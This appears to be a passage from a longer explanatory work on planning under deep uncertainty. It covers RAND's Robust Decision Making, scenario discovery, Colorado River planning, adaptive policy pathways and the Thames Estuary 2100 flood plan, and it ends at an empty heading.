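RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about computer war games. By the early 1980s, RAND analysts had built large combat simulations to advise on weapons and strategy. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British task force sailed south, colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to forecast the war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the long voyage left time to do the work. The modellers declined because they thought their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what the insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

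In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished two kinds of model. A consolidative model gathers everything known about a system and, once checked against reality, can substitute for that system, as an engineer's model of a bridge does. An exploratory model works out the consequences of many different assumptions without treating any one set as correct. Nobody can build a consolidative model of a war, but an exploratory one may still help. If a naval plan fails whenever enemy missiles hit more than half the time, its planners have learned to worry about missile accuracy, even though they don't know how often the missiles will hit. Britain has lost a ship to a missile attack that was more effective than expected.

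In 1996 Bankes, Lempert and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger applied this idea to greenhouse gas emissions. They compared two policies based on best estimates, one that did little and one that stabilised emissions, with an adaptive policy that could change course after observing climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Each best-estimate policy did well where its estimate was right but could fail badly otherwise. The adaptive policy avoided the worst errors. They did not find this surprising. A policy that can correct itself should do better than two that cannot, provided that clear evidence arrives early enough to act on.

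### From framing to revision

An RDM study starts with the people who have a stake in the decision. Together with the analysts, they sort the problem into four parts, which practitioners call XLRM:

- X, the uncertainties outside the planner's control;
- L, the levers, meaning the actions available to the planner;
- R, the relations that connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually in the form of a computer model;
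- M, the measures of success.

In these terms, a future fixes every X and a strategy is a choice of L.

David Robalino and Lempert followed these steps in an early study, published in 2000, of whether governments should tax carbon, subsidise low-carbon technology, do both or do neither. Their model simulated producers choosing among high-, medium- and low-emission energy sources. The producers know little about a new technology at first but learn from their own experience and from others who have tried it, and its costs may fall as more of them adopt it. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as future technology costs, producers' attitudes to risk and the damage from climate change.

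The next step is to choose the futures. Robalino and Lempert took a plausible range for each input from the economic literature and kept only the combinations that let the model reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Even so, futures that matched the past equally well differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by mid-century. A search program then looked for futures as unlike one another as possible and produced 1,611. Many later studies use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into equal slices and draws once from every slice, so that a few hundred futures cover each range evenly.

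The analysts then ran all four strategies in all 1,611 futures and calculated each strategy's regret in terms of world economic output. The strategies were adaptive. The tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession, because the analysts assumed that no government would keep it high through one. The subsidy ended once the technology had won a large enough share of the market or failed to win a minimum share after a set number of years. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two strategies, so the analysts went on to compare only those two.

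Four of the five inputs that most affected where the tax alone and the tax with a subsidy did badly concerned ways a useful technology can fail to spread, for example because people wait for others to try it first. The fifth was climate damage. The tax alone did best when technology spread easily and damage was small, and the combination did best otherwise. Adding the subsidy where the tax alone was better made results only slightly worse, but leaving it out where the combination was better made them much worse.

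Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only at this stage. They drew a chart showing which strategy a person should prefer for each pair of beliefs about these two conditions. The combination was the preferred strategy across most of the chart, so people with quite different views could support it. In the same way, the two trustees who put the probability of early AI at 40% and 55% could both agree to split the foundation's money.

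In a full RDM study, analysts use the failures to design new strategies, often with extra safeguards or rules for changing course, and then run the whole test again. They also look for futures that would overturn their conclusions. Robalino and Lempert used a program to search for such counterexamples among the inputs they had not examined closely. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones.

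Every run uses the relations built into the model, so a search through thousands of simulated futures will not find a failure that the equations rule out. The AI Futures Project discovered that its treaty lacked verification hardware because its writers had to describe what inspectors would do. An analyst who assumed that inspection works and varied only its cost could have run a million futures without noticing the problem. Analysts can reduce this weakness by running several models with different structures, but only if somebody has thought of those structures. Written scenarios have a different weakness, because a writer follows one chain of events at a time and may never combine a mild drought with fast population growth and a delayed project.

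### Scenario discovery

A study with thousands of runs produces a long table of successes and failures. Scenario discovery is a statistical search through that table for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999 for finding unusual regions in large datasets.

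Suppose a city tests a reservoir plan in 1,000 futures and the plan fails in 200 of them. PRIM starts with a "box" that holds all 1,000. It tries cutting a thin slice, often about 5% of the futures, from the top or bottom of each input's range, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. If the 50 futures with the highest river flow include only 2 failures, removing them leaves 950 futures with 198 failures, and the share rises from 20% to 20.8%. The method is "patient" because it makes many small cuts instead of a few large ones, so an early mistake does little harm. The result is a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst decides where to stop.

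Say that the analyst stops at a box with two conditions: average river flow more than 10% below the historical record, and demand for water growing by more than 1% a year. The box holds 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them. Two figures describe how good the box is:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box = 150 ÷ 180 ≈ 83%

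The plan fails in 50 of the other 820 futures, or about 6%. The city now knows that its plan is at serious risk of failing if the river shrinks while demand grows quickly, and is fairly safe otherwise.

Raising one of the two figures usually lowers the other. The first and last boxes below show what might have happened if the analyst had stopped later or earlier.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
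|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter | 110 | 104 | 52% | 95% |
| Chosen | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Wider | 300 | 180 | 90% | 60% |

An official who has to defend an expensive new pipeline may want the tighter box, where failure is nearly certain without the pipeline. Someone drawing up a watch list may prefer the wider box, which misses few failures. Analysts also try to keep the number of conditions small, because a box with nine may score well on both figures but be useless in a public meeting. To deal with the 50 failures outside the chosen box, they can set aside the 180 futures inside it and run PRIM again on the rest, which may reveal a second, quite different way for the plan to fail.

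These figures describe the futures that the analysts sampled and should not be read as probabilities. The plan fails in 20% of those futures, and the figure would have been higher if the analysts had included more dry futures, even with the same plan and climate. The description of the box is less sensitive to this choice than the overall failure rate, which is one reason RDM studies put more weight on the conditions under which a plan fails than on how many futures it fails in.

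PRIM also sets limits on each input separately, so the regions it finds are boxes. If the plan fails whenever demand exceeds supply, the border between success and failure is diagonal, and any box will either miss some failures or include some successes. Analysts can let the method set limits on combinations of inputs, which fits such cases better but makes the conditions harder to explain.

### The Colorado River Basin Study

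One of the most extensive applications of RDM concerns the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) estimated that almost 40 million people depend on the river for some or all of their household water. The river also irrigates nearly 5.5 million acres. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between the Upper Basin states (Wyoming, Utah, Colorado and New Mexico) and the Lower Basin states (Nevada, Arizona and California). An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres. A 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. These commitments total 16.5 million acre-feet a year, slightly more than the river's natural flow, which averaged about 16.4 million between 1906 and 2011. The system had coped until then partly because the Upper Basin states were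 not using their full share.

In January 2010, Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began the study with the seven states, looking ahead to 2060. The analysts used the agency's planning model, the Colorado River Simulation System, which follows the river month by month through 12 reservoirs, each with its own operating rules. They had 1,959 possible sequences of river flow: 103 from the measured record, 1,744 that drew on tree-ring evidence about earlier centuries, and 112 from climate models. Combining these with six demand scenarios and two versions of the later operating rules produced 23,508 futures.

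Fewer than 6% of the flow sequences came from climate models, although many hydrologists would consider those the best guide to a warming basin. If the analysts had reported only the share of all 23,508 futures in which the system failed, that figure would have mostly reflected the past climate. Scenario discovery partly avoided this problem because it identified the flows that cause failure, whatever their origin.

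The study measured many results, including hydropower, recreation and the health of the river's ecosystems, but its search for failures focused on two objectives. The Upper Basin had to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow to the Lower Basin, averaged over any ten years. The surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

Under existing management, the system missed both objectives in many futures. The Lower Basin was vulnerable when the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet, only about 9% less than the historical average, and the river also went through an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Reclamation called this condition "Low Historical Supply" because similar periods had already occurred. In climate model projections, the same failures occurred in futures at least 2°F warmer than the past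 unless precipitation rose to more than 5% above its historical average. The Upper Basin failed under a condition called "Declining Supply", which appeared only in the climate model projections, so a planner who tested the river only against its recorded history would have missed it.

Representatives of the states, cities, farms, tribes and conservation groups then put together four portfolios of remedies, such as conservation on farms and in towns, reuse of wastewater, and desalination. Portfolio B emphasised reliable supply, and Portfolio C emphasised the environment. Portfolio A included everything in either, and Portfolio D included only what B and C had in common. Each portfolio worked as an adaptive strategy, in which a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell (the next large reservoir upstream) every year, along with the flow over the previous five years. When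 these fell below set values, the manager started the next project on a list ranked by how much water each project yielded for its cost.

In the futures with declining supply, Lake Mead spent the fewest years at a critical level under portfolios A and B, which cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. C protected the lake less well, but its cost was more predictable, at $4.75–5.25 billion a year. D was the most widely acceptable because it consisted of what most participants agreed on, but for the same reason it could not cost or achieve as much as A. According to the study, its purpose was to provide a common technical foundation and leave the choice of portfolio to others. Reclamation and the states went on to develop options that had shown little regret in any portfolio.

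In 2015 Evan Bloom of RAND used the same model to test different thresholds for when the manager acted. A manager who started projects at earlier signs of trouble missed the objectives in fewer futures but faced a wider range of possible costs. Bloom also compared these adaptive strategies with two fixed ones. Carrying on as before had the highest regret in dry futures, and building everything at once had the highest regret in wet ones. The adaptive strategies' regret fell in between, though they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few years of river flow don't reliably predict the next thirty.

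He illustrated that problem with an imaginary planner who revises her beliefs as evidence comes in. In 2012 she gives a 50% chance to a declining supply, 25% to a severe decline, and 25% to everything else. The actual future is a severe decline, in which the river stays near its average until 2020 and then falls steadily. By 2040 she has ruled out the harmless futures but still cannot be sure whether the decline is severe. The difference matters because, in Bloom's illustrative plan, a basin in a drought like the recent one would need 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030, while a severe decline would require more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

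Bloom also found that if planners put the chance of a severe decline at about 30% or more, the options in the Basin Study would probably be insufficient, and the states would need larger changes, such as new prices and markets for water. This result is easy to overlook because it doesn't support any of the strategies tested, but it may be the most useful kind of result a robustness study can produce. Without it, people comparing four portfolios could assume that one of them must be good enough.

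### River operations after 2026

The rules that govern Lake Powell and Lake Mead date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes how Reclamation's 2012 trial of RDM began a continuing interest in these methods. The agency made them the basis of its environmental impact statement for the new rules, the formal review that American law requires before a federal agency makes a major decision.

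In the technical appendices to the draft, the Bureau of Reclamation explains why it gave no probabilities. Scientists expect the river to become drier, but they do not know by how much or how fast, and they have no agreed way to estimate how likely each level of flow is. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore assesses how wide a range of river flows each set of rules can handle while meeting the goals for each resource, and in which flows it is likely to fail. These assessments correspond to the robustness count and the failure search of the 2012 study.

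*Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (Callihan, 2026) describes how the final statement runs every alternative through 400 sequences of river flow. The Basin Study used 1,959. The smaller set may test the alternatives just as well, because extra dry sequences that resemble those already included add computing time but little information. Researchers studying the Colorado have recently looked for the smallest number of futures that still identifies the same robust policies.

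The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft published in January, found several ways to balance water use against storage if conditions improve. The choice is harder if they do not, because in critically dry futures even cuts larger than any the basin has seen may fail to stabilise the reservoirs. The public had until 2 March to respond to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups welcomed the change from earlier planning methods, which had assumed the river would soon recover. The coalition thought the draft showed why temporary measures in each new crisis could not continue. It said the choice was between managing risk deliberately and responding to a series of emergencies.

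Agreeing on the method did not settle the dispute over cuts. According to the *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), Reclamation had spent two and a half years working with people throughout the basin on the range of alternatives. But the seven states' own negotiations stalled for years, and the federal government released the final statement in July without a deal between them. Bolster (2026), in *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*, reported that the plan imposes cuts on Arizona, California and Nevada, while reductions in the upper basin are voluntary. The reactions Cohen collected in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* (2026) suggest that the plan met little enthusiasm.

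The government adopted its decision on 21 August. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) describes two layers: a ten-year framework that permits a broad range of operations, and detailed guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only. Officials will write later guidelines within the framework. This suits a river whose flow nobody can forecast, because officials can tighten or loosen the rules every few years without a new review. But it also postpones the hardest question, which is what managers will do when Lake Mead reaches a given level. An adaptive strategy in the Basin Study specified this in advance, whereas the framework leaves more of it to future negotiation between states that have just failed to agree.

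### Three related methods

RAND describes RDM as a general framework that analysts can combine with other methods for deep uncertainty. Three of these methods differ from RDM mainly in where the strategies come from or where the search for failure begins.

Many-objective RDM automates the invention of strategies. In ordinary RDM, people propose the strategies, and they tend to suggest variations on what they already do. Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues, who introduced the many-objective version in 2013, used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates strategies, keeps the better ones and recombines them over many rounds. It returns a set in which no strategy can improve on one objective, such as cost, without doing worse on another, such as reliability. Analysts then test that set across many futures. Four cities in North Carolina, including Raleigh and Durham, used the approach to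 coordinate their water plans even though each had its own objectives. However, the algorithm usually searches in a single best-estimate future, because repeating the search in thousands of futures takes too much computing. It may therefore discard a strategy that is mediocre in the expected future but sound in all the others before analysts can test its robustness.

Decision scaling starts by finding the conditions under which a particular project would fail. For a planned dam, an engineer raises the assumed temperature and changes the assumed rainfall in small steps, and maps the climates in which the dam would no longer deliver enough water. The engineer then uses climate models to judge whether those climates are likely enough to matter. *Confronting uncertainty in water resources planning and project design* (Ray and Brown, 2015) turns this approach into a procedure for the World Bank.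 The procedure begins with a quick screening, so that projects with little sensitivity to climate need no elaborate study. Older assessments began with climate projections and then estimated the effects on the project, so they could be no better than the projections. Decision scaling is simpler than RDM and uses probabilities more readily, but it works best where two or three measurable conditions account for most of the danger, which is often the case for a dam but seldom for a national policy.

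Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a strategy fails. If planners expect a flow of 15 million acre-feet, a strategy that meets its goal for any flow within 3 million of that figure is more robust than one that does so only within 2 million. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method searches only near the estimate, which may be far from the truth under deep uncertainty. A strategy that failed in one narrow band near 15 million and succeeded everywhere else would score worse than one that worked only near 15 million. Ben-Haim's defenders reply that the search has no distance limit and widens until it finds a failure, and that the method never assumes the estimate is nearly right. The first point is true but does not fully answer Sniedovich, because results beyond the first failure never affect the score.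 Info-gap seems most useful when people have an estimate they trust somewhat and want to know how much depends on it. In 2012 Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap and RDM to the same climate problem and reached similar but not identical recommendations.

### Whether these methods improve decisions

The most direct experimental evidence comes from a 2017 study in which Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Participants explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty to some participants as scenarios and to others as a forecast. The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

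This supports the claim that presentation changes choices, but it does not show whether the choices were better. A robust strategy gives up some performance in the expected future, so if the forecast had been reliable, the people who followed it would have chosen well. The experiment also tested only one part of the method. Participants did not build a model, argue with rivals about its assumptions or revise a plan over several years, and they had no fishery of their own at stake.

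Evidence from real decisions is thinner. RDM's developers have held workshops with water managers and asked for their views on the results. The developers say the field needs much more evaluation of this kind. Adoption has gone well, and the Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large American utilities, has recommended methods for deep uncertainty as best practice. This is some evidence for the methods, since experienced managers find them worth the effort, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions.

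To find out whether these methods improve decisions, someone would have to compare agencies that used them with similar agencies that did not, and wait long enough to see the results. The Colorado offers no such comparison, so it is hard to say what would have happened there without the Basin Study. In 2008, the water authority for Las Vegas began work on a new intake tunnel deep under Lake Mead, so that the city could still draw water if the lake fell very low. With its pumping station, the project cost about $1.5 billion. The tunnel is a good example of a robust choice, but the authority had made that choice two years before the Basin Study began.

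The river negotiations also test the claim that RDM helps opponents agree on what to do without first agreeing on a forecast. In 2012 the states agreed on a description of the conditions under which the system fails, which was an achievement given their long record of suing one another. By 2026 they still could not settle who should use less water. They seem to have disagreed more about who should bear the loss than about how dry the river will become. Better analysis can clarify such a conflict and may even intensify it, because each state can see exactly what it would lose under every proposal.

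Analysts also do not know how much the results depend on a study's starting point. RDM is meant to correct a poor initial framing through repeated testing and revision, but researchers have not yet established when two teams that start with different objectives and strategies would reach the same advice. A second practical obstacle is the need for a model. Reclamation already had a detailed simulation of its river when the Basin Study began, but the two sides in many other disputes have nothing comparable, and building one often costs more than a decision-maker can afford. Researchers have proposed a lighter version of RDM, in which experts and the people affected quickly build a rough model together, but it is unclear how much of RDM's benefit this version would keep.

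## The case for staged plans that change when set conditions are met

The simulated manager in the Colorado River Basin Study started each new project only when the reservoirs fell below set levels. Some planners build their method around such conditions. They commit to a few first steps, prepare several possible next ones, and write down in advance what would make them move from one to another. RDM can test this kind of plan, but staged planning focuses more on the order and timing of steps, so that planners know what must happen now, what can wait and for how long.

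Waiting has value because the planner will know more later. Suppose that a coastal town wants protection for a century, and that the sea may rise slowly or fast. A high wall costs 100. A low wall costs 40, but if the sea rises fast, the town has to pull it down and build the high one, for a total of 140. A low wall on oversized foundations costs 50, and the town can raise it later for another 60. With these invented figures, the total costs are as follows, with regret in brackets:

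| | High wall now | Low wall | Low wall on oversized foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea rises slowly | 100 (60) | 40 (0) | 50 (10) |
| Sea rises fast | 100 (0) | 140 (40) | 110 (10) |

The wall on oversized foundations always costs more than the cheapest option, but by no more than 10. The town spends an extra 10 at the start so that it can raise the wall later, and wastes that money if the sea rises slowly. The table's figures also depend on the town noticing a fast rise in time and then finding the money and the votes to raise the wall. Much of the difficulty with staged plans in practice is in meeting those two conditions.

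### Dynamic Adaptive Planning

In 2001 Warren Walker and colleagues published a general procedure, now usually called Dynamic Adaptive Planning, for making such plans. It grew out of Assumption-Based Planning, an older method in which planners list the assumptions an existing plan depends on and watch for signs that one of them is failing. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure in five steps.

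The planner states the objectives and constraints, and then assembles a basic plan. In the third step, the planner looks for ways the plan could go wrong or do better than expected, and acts on them before it starts. There are four kinds of action at this stage, which the town and its wall can illustrate:

- mitigating actions deal with harm that is likely, as when the town creates new salt marsh to replace what the wall will destroy;
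- hedging actions deal with harm that may or may not come, such as the oversized foundations;
- seizing actions take up a likely opportunity, for example by building the wall while the coast road is closed for repairs anyway;
- shaping actions change the chances of success, as when the town bans new houses behind the weakest stretch of coast.

In the fourth step, the planner sets up monitoring. A signpost is an indicator to be watched, such as sea level at the harbour, and a trigger is the value at which a prepared action starts. In the fifth step, the planner prepares responses. A defensive response protects the basic plan without altering it, a corrective one adjusts it, and a capitalising one takes advantage of favourable developments. If the assumptions behind the plan have clearly failed, the response is to reassess the whole plan.

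The procedure lists what a complete plan should contain but gives little guidance on working out the details. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that it does not explain how to find a plan's weak points or what order to do things in. It also does not explain how to choose between hedging against a danger now and waiting for a trigger. That choice determines whether the town pays for large foundations.

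### Tipping points and the pathway map

To fill these gaps, Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Walker and Judith ter Maat combined Walker's procedure with a technique for sequencing actions to create Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP). Planners using DAPP first define success in measurable terms, then work out when each possible action would stop meeting that definition.

The tipping point of a policy is the condition beyond which the policy no longer meets its objective. It differs from a tipping point in the climate, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, because a policy can fail without any abrupt change. The sea can rise smoothly until a wall is too low. The condition stays fixed, but the date it arrives, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the sell-by date, differs from one future to another. Analysts estimate this date by running an action through many simulated futures, year by year,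 and recording when it fails in each. They need only a rough date to draw up a plan, and might conclude that a wall will last 50 years on average, with a range of 40 to 60.

The analysts then draw a map that resembles a metro map. Time runs from left to right, and each action has a horizontal line that ends at the action's tipping point. Circles mark where a planner can change to another line. A pathway is any continuous route from the left edge to the right edge, and every pathway meets the minimum standard throughout.

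Haasnoot and colleagues give an example of a pathways map that covers 100 years and four possible actions. The existing policy starts to miss its targets after four years, so the planner has to switch to another action almost at once. Actions A and D meet the targets for the whole century in every scenario. B meets them for only about five years, so anyone who chooses it will soon have to switch again. C lasts the full century in every scenario except one, in which the planner has to move to A, B or D. The map shows nine pathways in all, and a scorecard beside it compares their costs and side effects. A government that expects to learn a great deal in the next five years might still choose B if it were cheap, and the map would show how soon it would have to decide again.

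People choose a few preferred pathways from the map, usually two to four, to suit different values. They work out what could disrupt each one and add signposts, triggers and prepared responses. The finished plan lists what to do immediately, what to do now to keep later choices available, and what to monitor. It defers all other actions until a trigger is reached.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

About two-thirds of the Netherlands is vulnerable to flooding from the sea or the large rivers. In 2007 the government set up a commission to advise on preventing future disasters. Its advice led to a Delta Act and to the Delta Programme, which plans flood protection and freshwater supply for future generations. The programme's chair said in 2010 that uncertainty about the climate, population and economy called for a new way of planning that kept options open and avoided lock-in, where early choices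 rule out later ones.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried out DAPP on a simplified version of one of the programme's problems. The IJsselmeer is a large lake behind a sea dam, and much of the country draws on it in dry periods. They defined success as no floods for 100 years, no harm to nature, and a shortage of fresh water no more than about once in ten years. The futures they considered had between 35 and 85 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, and a population that went from 16 million to either 12 or 24 million. Some of the actions they compared for the water supply were:

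| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the present lake levels more flexibly | 2030–2040 | little or none |
| Raise the lake 10 cm with the existing structures | 2050–2060 | little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | low |
| Raise the lake 60 cm in spring and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 | low |
| Change to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | medium |
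| Raise the lake 110 cm in spring and adapt the structures | after 2100 | medium |

Starting with the largest action would make little sense, because the country may never need it and can still take it later. The order of the smaller actions depends on what people want, but people with three different outlooks could all begin with more efficient use of water in the surrounding regions. When that stops being enough, which may be decades away, someone who trusts the government to control water would manage the lake levels, someone who puts nature and equality first would change what farmers grow and where, and someone who favors markets would look to new technology.

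The resulting plan required little at first. In demanding futures, the lake level might eventually have to be much higher, but not before 2080. To keep that option open, the government only needed planning rules to ensure that new buildings outside the dikes could cope with higher water. It could also fund research on hardier crops and ensure that any replacement sluice could handle a different lake level.

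No fast computer model of the lower Rhine existed, so Haasnoot and colleagues estimated their sell-by dates from expert judgement and earlier model results. A team can therefore draw a pathway map without the kind of simulation that the Colorado study relied on. But Haasnoot and colleagues regard proper computation as crucial for better dates. New model runs supported this view by showing that their pathways matched a target of one shortage in 100 years, which was much stricter than they had intended. With a target of one shortage in ten years, the existing policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. Experts who misjudge a sell-by date by 20 years can still put the actions in the right order, but they would start the next one at the wrong time.

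The Delta Programme included this case in its guide for planners and began developing its own pathways for flood risk and fresh water. Its task is harder than the case because pathways in different regions interfere with each other. For example, sending more of the Rhine's water north to fill the IJsselmeer leaves less in the western branches to hold back salt water from the sea. A pathways map is also easiest to read when it has a single main objective.

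### When to start

A tipping point gives the moment by which the next action has to be working. Most actions take years, so the trigger has to come earlier, and a simple formula shows by how much. Let L be the rise in sea level at which the present defence fails, r the rise each year, and T the lead time of the replacement in years. If the planner decides when the sea has risen by x, it will have risen by x + rT when the replacement is ready. The replacement is in time only if x + rT is no more than L, so the latest safe trigger is

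x = L − rT

or, in words, trigger level = tipping level − rate of change × lead time.

Suppose a town's sea defence copes with 50 cm of sea-level rise and takes 20 years to replace. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, it will rise 20 cm during the work, so the trigger for starting work has to be 30 cm. At 2 cm a year, it will rise 40 cm, so the trigger has to be 10 cm. A planner who kept the 30 cm trigger at the faster rate would start work in year 15 and finish in year 35. The old defence would be inadequate from year 25, leaving the town exposed for ten years.

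| Trigger | Sea rises 1 cm a year | Sea rises 2 cm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | on time | 10 years late |
| 10 cm | 20 years early | on time |

When the rate is uncertain, the planner has to weigh building twenty years too soon against being at risk of flooding for ten years. The low trigger will often be better for a city but worse for a marsh.

At 2.5 cm a year the formula gives a trigger of zero, so work would have to start immediately. At any faster rate it is already too late, and monitoring won't help. The time it takes to notice a change also matters. If officials check the sea level only once every five years, they may not notice that it has passed the trigger until five years later. At 2 cm a year, the sea would rise the whole 10 cm in that time. AI companies that tie new safeguards to capability thresholds in their safety frameworks face the same timing problem.

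A changing rate causes more trouble than a fast but steady one. If the sea is rising 1 cm a year when it reaches the 30 cm trigger, and the rate then grows by 0.1 cm a year every year, the sea passes 50 cm after a little over twelve years. The new defence is then more than seven years late, even though the trigger was correct for the measured rate. The r in the formula has to be the average rate over the coming lead time, which nobody can measure in advance.

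Planners can also shorten T. If the town designs the replacement and buys the land beforehand, it might need 12 years instead of 20. At 2 cm a year, the trigger then rises from 10 cm to 26 cm, which gives the town eight more years to find out whether it needs the new defence. Much of the early work in a good staged plan is cheap preparation of this kind.

### Thames Estuary 2100

Flood defences can take decades to plan and build. A catastrophic North Sea flood in 1953 led to demands for a barrier across the Thames. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the authorities chose a site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from the sea and main rivers in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for protecting the estuary until the end of the century. Other countries often cite it as a model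 of staged planning.

The barrier closes when forecasters expect a dangerous tide, to protect the land upstream. Walls downstream must hold back the highest storm tides without it, while those upstream only have to keep out ordinary high tides. If the upstream walls are too low, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and obstructs shipping. The Agency therefore uses different thresholds for different parts of the system, and Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets them out. The first two water levels below are for a storm tide with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, and are given in metres above the zero point of British maps.

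| Action | Threshold | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls 30–60 cm | storm tide at Southend above 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Improved or new barrier in service, downstream walls raised another 1–1.5 m | storm tide at the barrier above 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls 50 cm | average of 50 barrier closures a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise upstream walls another 50 cm | average of 50 closures a year again | 2100 | 2090 |

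The work must be finished before the estuary reaches each threshold, or tipping point, so the triggers for starting it come many years earlier.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes the seven options now open for the barrier itself. The Agency could upgrade the present barrier, with or without four areas of marsh downstream to store flood water, or build a new one further east, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. At any of the three sites, it could also install a second set of gates, with locks for ships, so that the barrier could close on many ordinary high tides. The versions with locks cost too much to justify on current projections, but the Agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks first. Its choice therefore depends partly on which site would be easiest to convert later.

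Every five years, staff check how the Thames estuary has changed, and every ten years they revise the plan. The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), covers ten indicators. They include physical conditions, such as sea level, river flows and the state of the walls, as well as population, property and public attitudes. Between 2009 and the review, the area's population rose by 14% to 1.42 million, and the value of its homes rose by 61% to £321 billion.

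When projections change, the Environment Agency changes the dates of the work but keeps the planned wall heights. Engineers can therefore settle the heights even though the timing depends on the climate. If the sea rises much faster than expected, the Agency can also switch to a different option. The original plan assumed 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, but the Agency considers it adaptable to as much as 2.7 m.

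### What the Thames reviews changed

The first full revision, in 2023, brought forward the deadline for the upstream walls by fifteen years because the Agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and found that ordinary high tides were already higher than it had thought. Better measurement can therefore move a deadline even if sea levels rise as projected.

Other changes had more to do with how long it takes to plan and build defences. The barrier option still has to be in service by 2070, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for choosing it moved from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. That raised the assumed lead time from 20 years to 30. The Agency also raised its allowance for planning the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. In ten years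 of trying to carry out the plan, it had learned at least as much about T in the formula as about r.

In 2012 the Agency favoured two options, upgrading the present barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the options differed less in their costs and benefits, so the Agency began considering all of them again and promised to reassess them by 2030. This is probably the best evidence in the plan's favour. An agency that had committed to Long Reach in 2012 would have had no reason to reconsider, and might well have sold or built on the land that the alternatives need.

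The estimated cost also rose. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts it at about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, roughly 50% more than the 2012 estimate. Part of the increase is due to inflation, but the defences were also deteriorating faster than expected, and engineers had come to understand them better.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because frequent use was wearing it out. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the officials estimated a new barrier would cost £20 billion or more, against earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion. The new estimate exceeds the Agency's published figure for the entire plan, which includes a replacement barrier. Building it could take up to 30 years.

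If London needs a new barrier in 2060 and it takes 30 years, the decision is due in 2030. If London needs it in 2050, the decision was due in 2020, three years before the Agency set its new deadline of 2040. These figures come from officials' warnings, reported second-hand. The Agency's guidance, last updated in December 2025, still gives 2070, and its flood director said publicly only that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. Thirty years is realistic, though, because the first barrier took about that long.

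The plan's threshold was a storm tide too high for the gates, but officials worried that the gates would wear out first. A policy can have several tipping points, and planners have to watch for whichever comes soonest. The Agency monitors the condition of its defences, which gave it a suitable signpost. In the ten-year review, the share of walls and embankments in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in about five years, and the reviewers suggested that the network might be ageing faster than planned.

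### Signals that are hard to read

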